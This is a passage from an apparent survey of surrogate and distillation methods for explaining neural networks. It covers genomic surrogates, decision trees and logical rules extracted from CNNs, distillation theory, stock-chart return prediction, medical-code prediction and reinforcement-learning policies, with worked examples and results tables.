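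The comparison with the standard wavelet is more informative because both rows use the same peak-counting procedure. It suggests that adapting the wavelet made a large difference. Some of the improvement may come from the parts of the loss that depend only on the maps. Setting the gradient term to zero would show how much the network contributed. The learned filters resemble ones that cosmologists already used to find peaks, which fits the expectation from physics that peaks carry much of the information. This resemblance makes the filters more credible as a description of the maps than of the ResNet.

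In a second application, Ha and colleagues used the changing brightness of one protein to train an LSTM, a network for sequences rather than a CNN, to predict whether a cell would successfully take in material from outside. They kept the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales and fitted a linear model to these 30 numbers. As in the first application, they fitted the final model to true outcomes rather than the network's outputs. The linear model explained about 10% more of the variance in those outcomes than the LSTM did. The learned wavelet responds to a large build-up followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists know about the process.

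### Surrogates of genomic networks

Biologists use CNNs to predict how a stretch of DNA behaves, for example whether it is accessible to proteins. The inputs are the letters A, C, G and T at each position, which are already meaningful, so a surrogate can keep them and put the nonlinearity elsewhere. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, do this with a method called SQUID. It makes 100,000 copies of a DNA sequence, with each letter having a 10% chance of mutating, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a model of the form

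φ = sum of letter effects (+ sum of pair effects), y = g(φ),

where g is a smooth curve fitted together with the effects. A separate component models how the network's outputs scatter around the curve.

The curve matters because these networks' outputs often level off. In the network ResidualBind-32, almost any two mutations in the seven-letter site where the protein AP-1 binds reduced the output to near its background level, so further mutations could lower it only slightly further. For one typical sequence, a linear model without the curve had a squared correlation of 0.584 with the network's output, while SQUID reached 0.862 without pair effects.

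Leaving out the curve can also create false interactions. Suppose each of two mutations divides the output by ten, so that it falls from 1 to 0.1 with either mutation and to 0.01 with both. The effects add up on a logarithmic scale. But fitting the output itself with a linear model and a pair term gives 1 − 0.9m₁ − 0.9m₂ + 0.81m₁m₂, where each m is 1 if that mutation is present, and the large last term looks like an interaction. Seitz and colleagues saw this in a sequence with three AP-1 sites. Every pair of sites appeared to have a positive interaction of similar size until the curve was included, when some interactions were positive and others negative. Whether two features interact therefore depends partly on the scale of the output, so interpreting the pair effects also requires looking at the fitted curve.

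SQUID's letter effects also predicted laboratory results better than the network's own response to single mutations. Across 15 regions of human DNA linked to disease, the average correlation with measured effects was 0.404 for SQUID and 0.358 for the network, Basenji-32. Seitz and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, since fitting to many variants averages out irregularities in the network's output that probably don't reflect biology. But these irregularities are part of the network's behaviour, so a surrogate that removes them may describe the biology better but the network less exactly.

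A sequence of 100 letters has 400 possible letter effects but 79,200 possible pair effects, and Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties modeling pair effects in longer sequences. To study only two binding sites, they can insert mutated copies of both into random DNA and fit the surrogate to the results. They did this for the proteins Nanog and Sox2, using a CNN called BPNet, and varied the distance between the sites from 0 to 32 letters. The strength of the interaction rose and fell periodically with distance, matching the turns of the DNA double helix.

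## When do trees, rules or several linear models work better than one?

A linear model gives each input the same effect in every image, so it can't describe a network that applies different rules to different images. The three-pixel network, for example, outputs 1 if a 0 comes directly after a 1 anywhere in the row. When the middle pixel is 0, the output equals x₁. When the middle pixel is 1, the output equals 1 − x₃. The best single linear model averages these two rules, so it gives the middle pixel a weight of zero and has an R² of only 0.5.

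A linear model tree reproduces the network exactly by testing x₂ and then using the linear model for that value. A decision tree, which ends in fixed answers instead of linear models, is also exact but contains three tests. It tests x₂ first, then x₁ if x₂ is 0 or x₃ if x₂ is 1. The logical rule "(x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0) or (x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0)" also reproduces the network exactly.

These surrogates are short because the image is tiny. For a row of 100 pixels, the logical rule needs 99 alternatives, one for each pair of neighbours. A large enough tree or rule can match any classifier on a finite set of images, so a fidelity score means little without the surrogate's size.

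### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN has the network label the training examples, then chooses the test that best separates the classes. It chooses another test for the examples on each side, and so on down the tree. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has very few examples left when it chooses the lower tests. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 examples for each test. If too few training examples reach a node, it generates more by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. The new examples must also satisfy every test on the path to the node.

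At each step, TREPAN expands the node with the highest value of

(share of inputs that reach the node) × (1 − agreement with the network at the node).

A test in Craven and Shavlik's trees can require that at least m of n conditions hold. One such test, "at least two of a, b and c", replaces five single-condition tests. The table gives their results with at most 15 tests per tree; none of the networks was a CNN.

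| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Agreement | Tests | Conditions in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 |

On protein-coding DNA, a standard algorithm trained on the true labels used 155 tests and was still slightly less accurate (90.3%). The promoter tree explains its network less well. Because there are two classes, we can infer from the figures that it repeated only about 40% of the network's errors, compared with about 90% for heart disease.

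TREPAN would probably do worse on photographs. Drawing each pixel independently produces images that look like noise, and a test on one pixel can give a different result if the object moves slightly.

### Trees that test whole images

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, replace single-pixel tests with filters as large as the image. Each node computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

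p = σ(β(w·x + b)),

where σ is the sigmoid and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each leaf has a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree outputs those of the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Because the branching probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train all the nodes together.

On MNIST digits, a CNN with two convolutional layers was 99.21% accurate. A soft tree with eight levels of filters reached 94.45% when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when its targets combined the true labels with the CNN's predictions.

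Frosst and Hinton report accuracy, not fidelity, but the accuracies limit what the fidelity can be. The CNN misclassified 0.79% of the test images and the distilled tree misclassified 3.24%. The two must disagree on at least the difference between these figures and at most their sum, so they agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of images. The same calculation gives between 93.7% and 95.2% for the tree trained only on true labels. Using the CNN's predictions therefore produced a closer copy, although a more accurate tree tends to agree more with an accurate CNN anyway.

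A reader can follow one prediction by looking at eight of the tree's 255 filters. Some filters are easy to interpret because few classes reach them. In a smaller tree, one node separated only 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to the strokes that would close the open side of a 3.

The match can be much worse on other data. On a data set of numerical measurements of printed letters, an ensemble of networks was 95.9% accurate and the soft tree distilled from it 81.0%, so they agreed on at most 85.1% of cases.

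### A linear model at every leaf

Sun, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Cracking the Black Box*, fitted linear model trees to an LSTM (not a CNN) that estimates the value of actions in ice hockey and soccer. For a hockey shot, one of the network's outputs is the probability that the home team will score the next goal.

At each node, their algorithm splits the examples into groups of at least 100, using the test that most reduces the variance of the network's output within the groups. It then removes tests that don't improve the linear fits enough to justify the extra weights. Sun and colleagues also created unusual situations, for instance by replacing a pass far from the goal with a shot, and had the network evaluate them. Players rarely shoot from that far away, so match data alone would give the tree few examples of how distance lowers a shot's value.

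The best tree for the value of hockey shots had a typical error of 0.012, compared with 0.139 for a model that always outputs the average, which gives an R² of about 0.99. The best R² was lower, about 0.64, for the change in scoring probability produced by a soccer pass. Sun and colleagues did not report a single linear model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the splitting contributed to the fit.

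The hockey tree is also very large. Its splits use the ten most important features 725 times in total, so it has at least 726 leaves, each with its own linear model. Each input describes ten successive events with about 39 numbers per event, so if every linear model uses all of these numbers, the tree has around 280,000 weights.

Sun and colleagues drew only the top few levels of such trees, but even this partial view helped them find a mistake in their data processing. A tree fitted to an early version of the hockey network split frequently on the duration of events, which hockey experts found implausible. The researchers then discovered that their processing had leaked information about the outcome into the duration feature. A tree fitted directly to the outcomes might have exposed the same mistake, since the leak was in the data.

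### Rules that slide across the image

A logical rule can apply at every position, as a CNN's filters do. The rule "somewhere in the row, a 1 comes directly before a 0" reproduces the three-pixel network and its equivalent for a row of any length. *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2020) extracts such rules from CNNs whose layer outputs can each take only two values. It also converts the input images to patterns of pure black and white dots.

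For each filter, a search algorithm looks for a formula that imitates the filter's output on small patches of the image. The formula has up to k alternatives, each listing pixels that must be on or off. Max pooling becomes a logical "or", and another formula imitates the final layer. Together, the formulas imitate the whole network.

With k = 40, this layer-by-layer copy agreed with the network more often than a formula learned only from the input images and the network's final predictions. The advantage was clear on MNIST and small pictures of clothing, but slight on CIFAR-10. The method needs a network built for it, so it can't explain an ordinary CNN that is already trained.

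Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas for real data are too large to inspect by eye. They therefore add up all the alternatives in a formula to make one picture, with white for pixels that must be on and black for pixels that must be off. With 150 alternatives, the pictures look like blurred digits. But adding the alternatives discards information about which pixels must occur together. In the three-pixel rule, x₂ must be off in one alternative and on in the other, so it cancels out and the picture shows only x₁ in white and x₃ in black, the same pattern as the linear surrogate's weights.

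### Rules about filters

In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) write rules about a CNN's filters instead of its pixels. They measure how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds to each training image. A filter counts as "on" for an image if its response exceeds 0.6 times its average response plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. A rule-learning algorithm then learns rules with exceptions from these on/off values. One such rule labels an image a bathroom if the "bathtub" filter is on, the "bed" filter is off and no exception applies.

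The names come from comparing objects that people have outlined in the images with the area where a filter responds. A filter that responds to several objects gets a combined name, such as "cabinets door", so a short rule can still be ambiguous. The rules also replace only the layers after the last convolution, so the CNN still has to compute the filter responses.

Fidelity generally fell as Padalkar and colleagues added classes, which they attribute to the information lost in reducing each response to on or off. They measure readability by the size of the rule set, citing experiments in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. To get smaller sets, they retrained the CNN with a method that makes each class depend on fewer filters. They report significantly smaller sets with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. However, these rules describe the retrained network rather than the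 original.

A tree can replace the rules. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a decision tree after a CNN's convolutional layers. Each test in the tree uses a weighted sum of only a few features. They found that relatively small groups of neurons accounted for the classifications.

### When is a tree cheap to extract?

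*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) formally defines distillation for classifiers. Given a network f and a random sample of inputs from some population, the task is to find a model g in a chosen class, such as small decision trees, for which the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε. The method must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the population. An algorithm that learns from examples has only the inputs and their labels, but a distillation algorithm can also use the network's weights.

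This access can greatly reduce the computation needed to find a tree. Finding the smallest tree that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Querying the network doesn't remove this difficulty. Boix-Adserà avoids it by assuming that the network already represents the tree's intermediate steps. Each path down from the top of a tree is a combined condition, such as "x₃ is 1 and x₇ is 0". Under this assumption, each such condition has a weighted sum of the network's internal activations that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, with weights below a certain size.

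The algorithm first checks which single conditions the activations represent in this way. It keeps those in a list, adds one more condition to each, and checks again. The list stays manageable because activations and weights of limited size can represent only a limited number of conditions. The algorithm then builds the best tree it can from the list.

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to reproduce random trees with 100 yes/no inputs. With one setting, it recovered all five of the depth-three trees, with a match that rounds to 100%, after checking about 18,000 of roughly 1.3 million possible conditions. At depth five, checking 0.02% of the conditions was enough to match between 97% and 100% of inputs. The tests were favourable because a small tree had generated the labels in every case. A CNN trained on photographs probably doesn't compute a small tree over pixels, and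 Boix-Adserà notes that extracting one may then be impossible.

### How many inputs does distillation need?

Boix-Adserà proves that ln(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough to imitate a network with an error of at most ε and confidence 1 − δ, if the chosen class of models can match the network as closely as desired on any population. This holds however complicated the network is. An error of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 300 inputs.

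The proof arranges all possible inputs in a list. For any point in the list, the class contains a surrogate that matches the network on everything up to that point. The algorithm draws n inputs, finds the one furthest down the list, and picks the surrogate that matches up to there. The probability that more than ε of the population lies beyond that point is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, because all n inputs would have to come from the rest. With n = ln(1/δ)/ε, this is at most δ.

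There are finitely many digital images of a given size. In that case, the theorem requires no sample, because the class must contain an exact copy of the network. The theorem does not account for the computation needed to find that copy, which may be enormous.

A readable surrogate usually can't match a CNN perfectly, so a realistic aim is an error within ε of the best surrogate's in its class. Boix-Adserà shows that this can take far more sampled inputs than when a perfect match exists. In the proof, the network always outputs 0, the possible inputs form pairs, and every surrogate in the class wrongly outputs 1 for one input in each pair. The best surrogate errs on the rarer input of each pair, so finding it takes enough samples to learn which input is rarer. For ε = 0.01, that means sampling at least a quarter as many inputs as there are possible inputs. For some classes on infinite input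 spaces, no finite number of samples is enough.

Knowing the network completely doesn't help here, because the missing information is about the population. This worst case relies on a very flexible class of surrogates. Distillation never needs more samples than learning from labels, and for a linear classifier the standard bound on the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

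### A handful of local models

Another way to handle a network with several regimes is to fit many local surrogates and keep a few that work well on many inputs. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with up to 500 local surrogates and measures how well each one matches the original model at every data point. It then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the surrogate that improves the set most. This procedure achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible set of the same size would give.

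On several data sets, five local models matched the original model about as well as all 500 did. The experiments used twelve tabular data sets and no images. The original model was a neural network for four of the data sets.

A small set of models still needs a rule for choosing which one to use. For inputs used in the fitting, Seppäläinen and colleagues choose the model whose output is closest to the original's, which requires already knowing the original's output. For a new input, they use the model assigned to the most similar training input. On census data, a single linear model was within the error tolerance for only about 60% of training cases, fewer than the sets of local models achieved. On new cases, however, the single model had a lower average error than even the full set of local models.

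Coverage can therefore make a set of models look better than it is. For the three-pixel network, the models "always 0" and "always 1" cover all eight images, since one of them is right for each image. But choosing between them requires knowing the network's answer, so they explain nothing. The models x₁ and 1 − x₃ do explain the network, because a single pixel determines which one to use.

### How much can a person still follow?

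| Surrogate | To follow one prediction | To follow the whole surrogate | Match with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN tree, protein-coding DNA | a few tests | 10 tests with 36 conditions | 92.4% agreement |
| Soft tree, digits | 8 filters | 255 filters | 96.0–97.6% agreement |
| Linear model tree, hockey shots | one path and one linear model | at least 725 tests and 726 linear models | R² of about 0.99 |
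| Five local models, tabular data | one linear model and the most similar training case | five linear models and the training data | similar to 500 local models |

The rows come from different tasks and networks, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. The table does show that a person may be able to follow each prediction without understanding the whole surrogate. Eight filters are enough to explain why the soft tree classified an image as a 3, but finding out whether the tree ever uses a particular pixel would mean checking all 255 filters.

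The number of parts is also only a rough guide to readability. A rule with three accurately named objects is easier to understand than a single filter with 784 weights, though each could count as one test. Another drawback of trees is that small changes in the data can produce quite different tests.

The most useful comparison for a particular CNN would be a plot of fidelity against size for each kind of surrogate, fitted at several sizes. In the three-pixel network, adding one test and a second linear model raises R² from 0.5 to 1, which clearly justifies the extra length. If fidelity rises only slightly each time the tree doubles in size, the network probably doesn't switch between a few simple rules, or it switches based on something the tree's features can't express.

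## What strategies have been recovered from trained CNNs?

A strategy is a rule that predicts the network's output from features of the input. We could check a proposed strategy for the three-pixel network on all eight inputs. For a network trained on real data, a readable strategy usually predicts only part of the behaviour, so we need to know how large that part is and what remains.

### Stock charts

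*(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends* (Jiang, Kelly and Xiu, 2021) trained CNNs to predict a stock's future return from a picture of its recent price chart. The smallest charts are 32 pixels high and 15 wide, and cover five trading days with three columns of pixels per day. A pixel in the left column marks the opening price, a vertical bar in the middle column runs from the day's lowest price to its highest, and a pixel in the right column marks the closing price. Bars at the bottom show trading volume, and a line shows the moving average. The network for these charts has two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 filters. It outputs the probability that the stock's return will be positive over the next 5, 20 or 60 trading days, and each period has its own network.

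Jiang and colleagues found that the predictive patterns were largely distinct from the trend signals that finance researchers usually study. To interpret them, they regressed the network's probabilities on each stock's characteristics and on the data points in the chart. According to *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?* (Dixon and Zeng, 2024), these regressions traced much of the network's success to scaling prices to fit a fixed height, which makes the shape of the price path more important than the price itself. The regressions did not show which shapes mattered.

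Dixon and Zeng trained their own version of the network on US stocks from 1993 to 2000 and applied it to charts from 2001 to 2019. At each date, they ranked the stocks by predicted probability and divided them into ten equal groups. Over the following week, the top group's average annualized return was 48% and the bottom group's was -32%. Buying the top group and selling the bottom group short would have returned an annualized 80%, although an investor probably couldn't achieve this in practice.

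Dixon and Zeng averaged the charts in each group pixel by pixel to find out what they had in common. In the top group, prices tended to fall over the five days while volume rose. Most strikingly, the last day's closing price was almost always at the lowest position in the chart. The bottom group showed roughly the opposite pattern, with less steep trends.

They turned these observations into four measures. One is the stock's return over the five days. Another, the relative last close, is

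x₅ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/4,

where each x is a day's closing price after rescaling. If the rescaled closes are 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.92, the relative last close is −0.05. The relative last volume applies the same formula to trading volume. The last measure, the relative last close change, applies it to the gap between each day's close and the midpoint of that day's high and low, so it is negative if the stock closed unusually near the bottom of its range on the last day. (One formula in the paper uses the day's low instead of the midpoint.)

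Regressing the network's probabilities on these four measures gives a linear surrogate. The table shows how much of the variation in the predictions each measure explains alone and how much all four explain together.

| Measure | Weekly predictions | Monthly predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day return | 8% | 2% |
| Relative last close | 16% | 7% |
| Relative last close change | 15% | 15% |
| Relative last volume | 6% | 7% |
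| All four | 31% | 24% |

The strategy is a form of short-term reversal. The network predicts that a stock is more likely to rise if it has fallen over the past week, especially if it closed low on the last day with high volume. Dixon and Zeng suggest that such falls are often overreactions, which the market then corrects.

The weights are less certain than the general rule, because the measures overlap. Dixon and Zeng also fitted logistic regressions to whether the network's probability exceeded 50%. When the relative last close was the only measure in the regression, an increase of one standard deviation in it lowered the chance of exceeding 50% by 21 percentage points. The decrease was only 5 points when the other three measures were included, and it became an increase of 5 points when further measures of the chart's shape were added. Moving the last closing pixel in a chart and running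 the network again would show how much the network depends on the last close, with no need to separate its effect statistically from those of the other measures.

Most of the variation in the predictions remains unexplained. Dixon and Zeng added the average level, slope and curvature of several parts of the chart, but this raised the share explained for weekly predictions only from 31% to 34%. The unexplained variation could include interactions between days, or irregularities that a second network trained on the same charts would not share. Comparing the residuals of two such networks could distinguish these possibilities, since only patterns that both networks learned would appear in both.

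Last-day reversal only partly explains the five-day network's predictions, and it works much less well for networks that use 20-day charts. The same kinds of measures explain 17% of the variation in those networks' weekly predictions, 3% in their monthly predictions and 1% in their quarterly ones. Dixon and Zeng point out that 20-day charts contain four times as much information and that the network is more complex.

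### Why the rule explains returns better than predictions

The same four measures explain 73% of the variation in the weekly returns of a portfolio based on the CNN, and 48% for monthly returns. These figures are much higher than 31% and 24% because they describe portfolio returns, while the lower figures cover about 27 million separate predictions, one for each stock at each date. To get the higher figures, Dixon and Zeng built a portfolio from each measure by buying the 10% of stocks at one end of the ranking and selling short the 10% at the other. They then regressed the CNN portfolio's returns on those of the four portfolios.

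Each portfolio contains hundreds of stocks, so anything peculiar to one stock mostly averages out. A simplified model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network's score for a stock is R + U, where R follows the rule and accounts for 31% of the score's variance, and U is unrelated to R. Suppose also that the stock's next return is λR plus luck specific to that stock, where λ is the same for every stock but changes from week to week.

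If R and U follow bell curves, the gap in R between the top and bottom tenths of stocks ranked by the network's score is √0.31 ≈ 0.56 times the gap when stocks are ranked by R itself. The network's portfolio therefore earns about 56% of what the rule's portfolio earns that week, whether that is a gain or a loss. With enough stocks, the luck averages out and the rule explains nearly all the variation in the network portfolio's returns, even though it explains only 31% of the variation in the network's scores.

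In real markets, U may also be related to returns, which would lower the share explained. But as the example shows, 73% measures how closely the returns of different portfolios move together. Those portfolios may hold quite different stocks, so the figure can't be read as the surrogate's fidelity.

The 73% also doesn't mean that the rule is almost as profitable as the network. Portfolios based on single measures earned between 17% and 57% a year with weekly trading, compared with 80% for the CNN portfolio. These results show that the measures predict actual returns, so a regression fitted to the returns without the network might find a similar rule.

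### Rising stocks that keep rising

In the CNN's top group, 24% of the stocks had risen over the previous five days, whereas a pure reversal rule would fill that group with stocks that had fallen. Dixon and Zeng therefore split the stocks into those that had risen and those that had fallen or stayed level, then ranked each set separately by the network's probability.

| Past five days | Network's ranking within the half | Annualised return over the next week |
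|---|---|---|
| Rose | Top tenth | 24% |
| Rose | Bottom tenth | −45% |
| Fell or level | Top tenth | 64% |
| Fell or level | Bottom tenth | −20% |

The stocks in the second and third rows changed direction, which fits the reversal rule. The stocks in the other two rows kept moving in the same direction, and the network had ranked them correctly. The averaged charts for these two rows show a clear trend over the five days, without the extreme last close that marks the reversal pattern. Dixon and Zeng conclude that the network had also learned to recognise trends that persist.

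A portfolio that bought the persistent risers and sold the persistent fallers short earned about 42% a year with weekly trading, while the equivalent reversal portfolio earned about 105%. Their returns had a correlation of only 0.21, which suggests that the two portfolios depend on different patterns. When Dixon and Zeng weighted stocks by company size, however, the persistence portfolio earned almost nothing, so the effect probably comes from small companies.

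This evidence doesn't fully establish that the network uses a second rule. A single reversal rule that gives extra weight to the last day could also favour some rising stocks. Suppose the score is minus the week's return minus four times the last day's return. A stock that rose 3% over the week but fell 1% on the last day would score −3 + 4 = 1, while a stock that didn't move would score 0. The averaged chart for the top tenth of rising stocks does show a slowdown or small reversal on the last day.

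A stronger test would be to fit the linear surrogate separately to the two halves. If the weights were similar, one rule would be enough. If they differed, a small linear model tree that first splits on the sign of the past return should replace the single model. The tree's gain in fidelity over the single model would then show how much of the unexplained 69% the second rule accounts for.

### Medical codes from hospital notes

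US hospitals assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to each patient's stay, mostly for billing. DR-CAML is a CNN that predicts these codes from the discharge summary, the note that describes the stay. It slides its filters along the words of the note and uses an attention mechanism to give some parts of the text more weight than others for each code.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, imitated DR-CAML with 8,922 linear models, one for each code. The features are word counts, so each model adds up the weights of the words in the note, regardless of their order. Each model is trained to predict the logarithm of the network's probability for its code, so with natural logarithms, a word with a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the predicted probability each time it appears.

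A linear model based on word counts gives "pneumonia" the same weight wherever it appears in the note, which avoids one problem that linear models have with pixels. But word counts discard word order, which the CNN can use. The phrases "pneumonia, no fracture" and "fracture, no pneumonia" contain the same words, so the linear model must give them the same score. The CNN's filters cover neighbouring words, so they can respond differently to the two phrases.

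The surrogate consists of 8,922 linear models with about 50,000 weights each, or about 446 million in total, while DR-CAML itself has millions of parameters. The lasso penalty sets many of the surrogate's weights to zero. Nobody could read all the models, but someone interested in one code only needs to read one.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues compared the models' outputs with the network's on notes they had not used for fitting. They also tested a logistic regression trained directly on the true codes.

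| Agreement with DR-CAML | Surrogate | Regression on the true codes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.794 | 0.036 |
| Linear correlation (Pearson) | 0.498 | −0.195 |
| AUC, average over codes | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| F1, all decisions pooled | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| F1, average over codes | 0.052 | 0.012 |

The surrogate matches the network much better than the regression does, but how closely it matches depends heavily on the measure. AUC is the probability that the surrogate gives a higher score to a note that the network assigns a code than to a note that the network doesn't. F1 combines the share of the surrogate's assignments that the network also makes with the share of the network's assignments that the surrogate also makes. AUC therefore measures only how the surrogate ranks the notes, while F1 measures its yes-or-no decisions, here with a threshold of 0.5.

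AUC and F1 can differ completely for a rare code. Suppose the network assigns a code to 10 notes out of 10,000, and the surrogate gives those 10 notes its highest scores, but none is above 0.5. The AUC is then 1 and the F1 is 0. The results for DR-CAML suggest that the surrogate ranks notes well but often fails to reproduce the network's decisions, especially for rare codes. Rare codes count as much as common ones in the average over codes.

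The surrogate also ranked notes by their true codes almost as well as the network did, with an average AUC of 0.901, compared with 0.906 for the network and 0.561 for the direct regression. But only 48% of the surrogate's eight highest-scoring codes for each note were correct, compared with 70% for the network and 54% for the regression. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suspect that fitting a separate model to each code loses information about how common the codes are relative to one another.

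The method also produced good rankings for two networks that are not CNNs. The rank correlation was 0.736 for HAN, a recurrent network that processes the words in sequence, and 0.838 for TransICD, a transformer that predicts only the 50 most common codes.

### Do the explanations make sense to a clinician?

To explain a prediction, Wood-Doughty and colleagues find the four-word sequence with the highest average weight in the note and show it with five words on either side. For the code "foreign body in main bronchus", the surrogate and DR-CAML's attention mechanism both selected a passage about an examination of the airways that found a large plug of mucus. For a code for major depression, DR-CAML's passage mentioned depression and a suicide attempt, while the surrogate's mentioned that psychiatrists had evaluated the patient. Such an evaluation may predict the code well without being the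 reason the network assigned it.

In the study that introduced DR-CAML, a clinician judged whether passages chosen by several other models were informative. Wood-Doughty and colleagues had no clinician ratings of the surrogate's passages, so they trained a classifier to predict the clinician's judgments. On 99 notes, the classifier labeled 52 of the surrogate's passages as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's and 35 of the direct regression's.

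These numbers are weak evidence that the surrogate's explanations are as good as the network's, and no evidence that they are better. The classifier agreed with the clinician's ratings only 67.2% of the time, and calling every passage uninformative would have been right about 55% of the time. After allowing for the classifier's uncertainty, the 95% intervals were 34 to 54 for the surrogate and 34 to 53 for DR-CAML. Even if a clinician judged a passage to be a sensible reason for the code, the network might still depend on something else in the note.

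### Agents that play games and control machines

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Reinforcement learning trains it to collect as much reward as possible over time, for example by winning points in a game. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A surrogate policy can replace the agent as well as explain it.

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025) use concept-based distillation to make reinforcement learning agents that rely on neural networks easier to interpret.

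A single linear policy can average out an effect that depends on the situation, whether its inputs are pixels or concepts. Suppose an agent in a driving game steers left around obstacles if the left lane is free and right otherwise. If the two cases are equally common, the linear policy may give "obstacle ahead" a weight of zero for steering, even though obstacles are why the agent steers. Using a separate linear model for each case avoids this.

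### Why small errors compound

An agent's actions help determine its next inputs, whereas misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next. After one wrong move, a surrogate imitating an agent may face a situation that the original agent would never have reached. The data used to fit the surrogate contain few examples of what to do there, so another mistake is more likely.

Suppose a surrogate copies the original agent's choice 99% of the time. It would make an average of two mistakes on 200 unrelated photographs. But if it plays a 200-move game and never recovers from its first mistake, an average of 114 moves will come at or after that mistake. When mistakes are rare, doubling the length of the game roughly quadruples the number of affected moves.

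Errors can also build up without any single bad decision. For example, an agent might balance a pole whose tilt at each step changes from x to 1.2x + u, where u is the agent's push. The original agent uses u = −0.25x, so the tilt shrinks by 5% at every step. A ridge penalty might shrink the surrogate's weight to −0.19. If the average tilt in the original agent's data is zero, the surrogate has an R² of 0.94 on that data. But with the surrogate in control, the tilt grows by 1% at every step and is more than seven times its original size after 200 steps. A high R² on the original agent's inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the surrogate can do the task.

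One remedy is to collect data from the situations that the surrogate reaches. DAGGER and VIPER, two earlier methods, let the surrogate act, record what the original agent would have done in the same situations, and refit the surrogate to the enlarged data set. This requires continued access to the original agent, which researchers may not have.

### Linear policies that concentrate on costly mistakes

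In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) propose training a surrogate using only a fixed set of recordings of the original agent and the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will bring. The surrogate calculates a weighted sum of the input features for each possible action and turns these sums into probabilities with softmax. The paper doesn't describe any of the agents in its experiments as a CNN, and the inputs are measurements such as a car's position.

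Ordinary imitation, known as behavioural cloning, treats every departure from the original agent's policy as equally bad. A linear policy usually can't copy a complex one everywhere, so Dispoto and colleagues also take into account what each mistake costs. They use the advantage

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in situation s and then following the original policy, and V(s) is the expected future reward from following that policy straight away. If two actions have expected rewards of 10 and 9.9, confusing them hardly matters. If the rewards are 10 and −20, the surrogate should get the choice right even if this makes it less accurate elsewhere. Training increases the surrogate's average advantage and penalises differences between its action probabilities and the original agent's.

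The method comes from a guarantee on how much reward the surrogate can lose:

surrogate's reward − original's reward ≥ A − γd² / (2(1 − γ)³).

Here A is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the situations the original agent visits, and d is the largest difference between the two policies in any situation. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can be at most 100, yet with d at 0.01 the last term allows a loss of 49.5. Real losses may be far smaller than this worst case, but a close match guarantees little when the effects of an action last a long time.

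Dispoto and colleagues tested the method on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions. They numbered the actions so that several produced almost the same force, so a surrogate can choose a different action from the original agent without harm. Behavioural cloning alone came close to the original agent's score. Adding the advantage raised the average score further and made scores vary less across repeated runs. Both versions used recordings of at most ten of the original agent's attempts.

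In a second task, a car in a valley had to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb out. The linear policy again performed about as well as the original agent, and this time behavioural cloning was enough. Dispoto and colleagues explain that small errors have little effect here, whereas in the first task they quickly make the pole fall. The weights were easy to interpret. For the actions that push left, the car's position had a large weight, which fits the need to back up the slope before accelerating to the right.

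### A trading rule with two inputs

The clearest strategy came from an agent that traded a financial asset. At each step, it could buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing, and its reward was the gain or loss from the next price change. Its inputs included the time, prices and the sizes of waiting orders. Its policy came from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rather than from a neural network.

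In the linear policy, two inputs dominated: the number of units that traders were offering to buy at the best available price, and the number they were offering to sell. Dispoto and colleagues summarise the policy as buying if the first number is larger and selling short if the second is. This makes economic sense, since a surplus of buyers tends to push the price up. The researchers report that the linear policy captured most of the relevant information and earned a satisfactory profit compared with the original agent.

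By contrast, XGBoost's own importance scores made most of the inputs appear important. The other inputs may have affected the original agent's estimates without often changing its most profitable decisions, or the agent may have used them in combinations that a linear policy can't represent. The surrogate's profit can't distinguish between these explanations, because its training directly rewarded profitable actions as well as imitation. It would be more informative to measure how often the two policies make the same decision, especially when the numbers of buyers and sellers are nearly equal.

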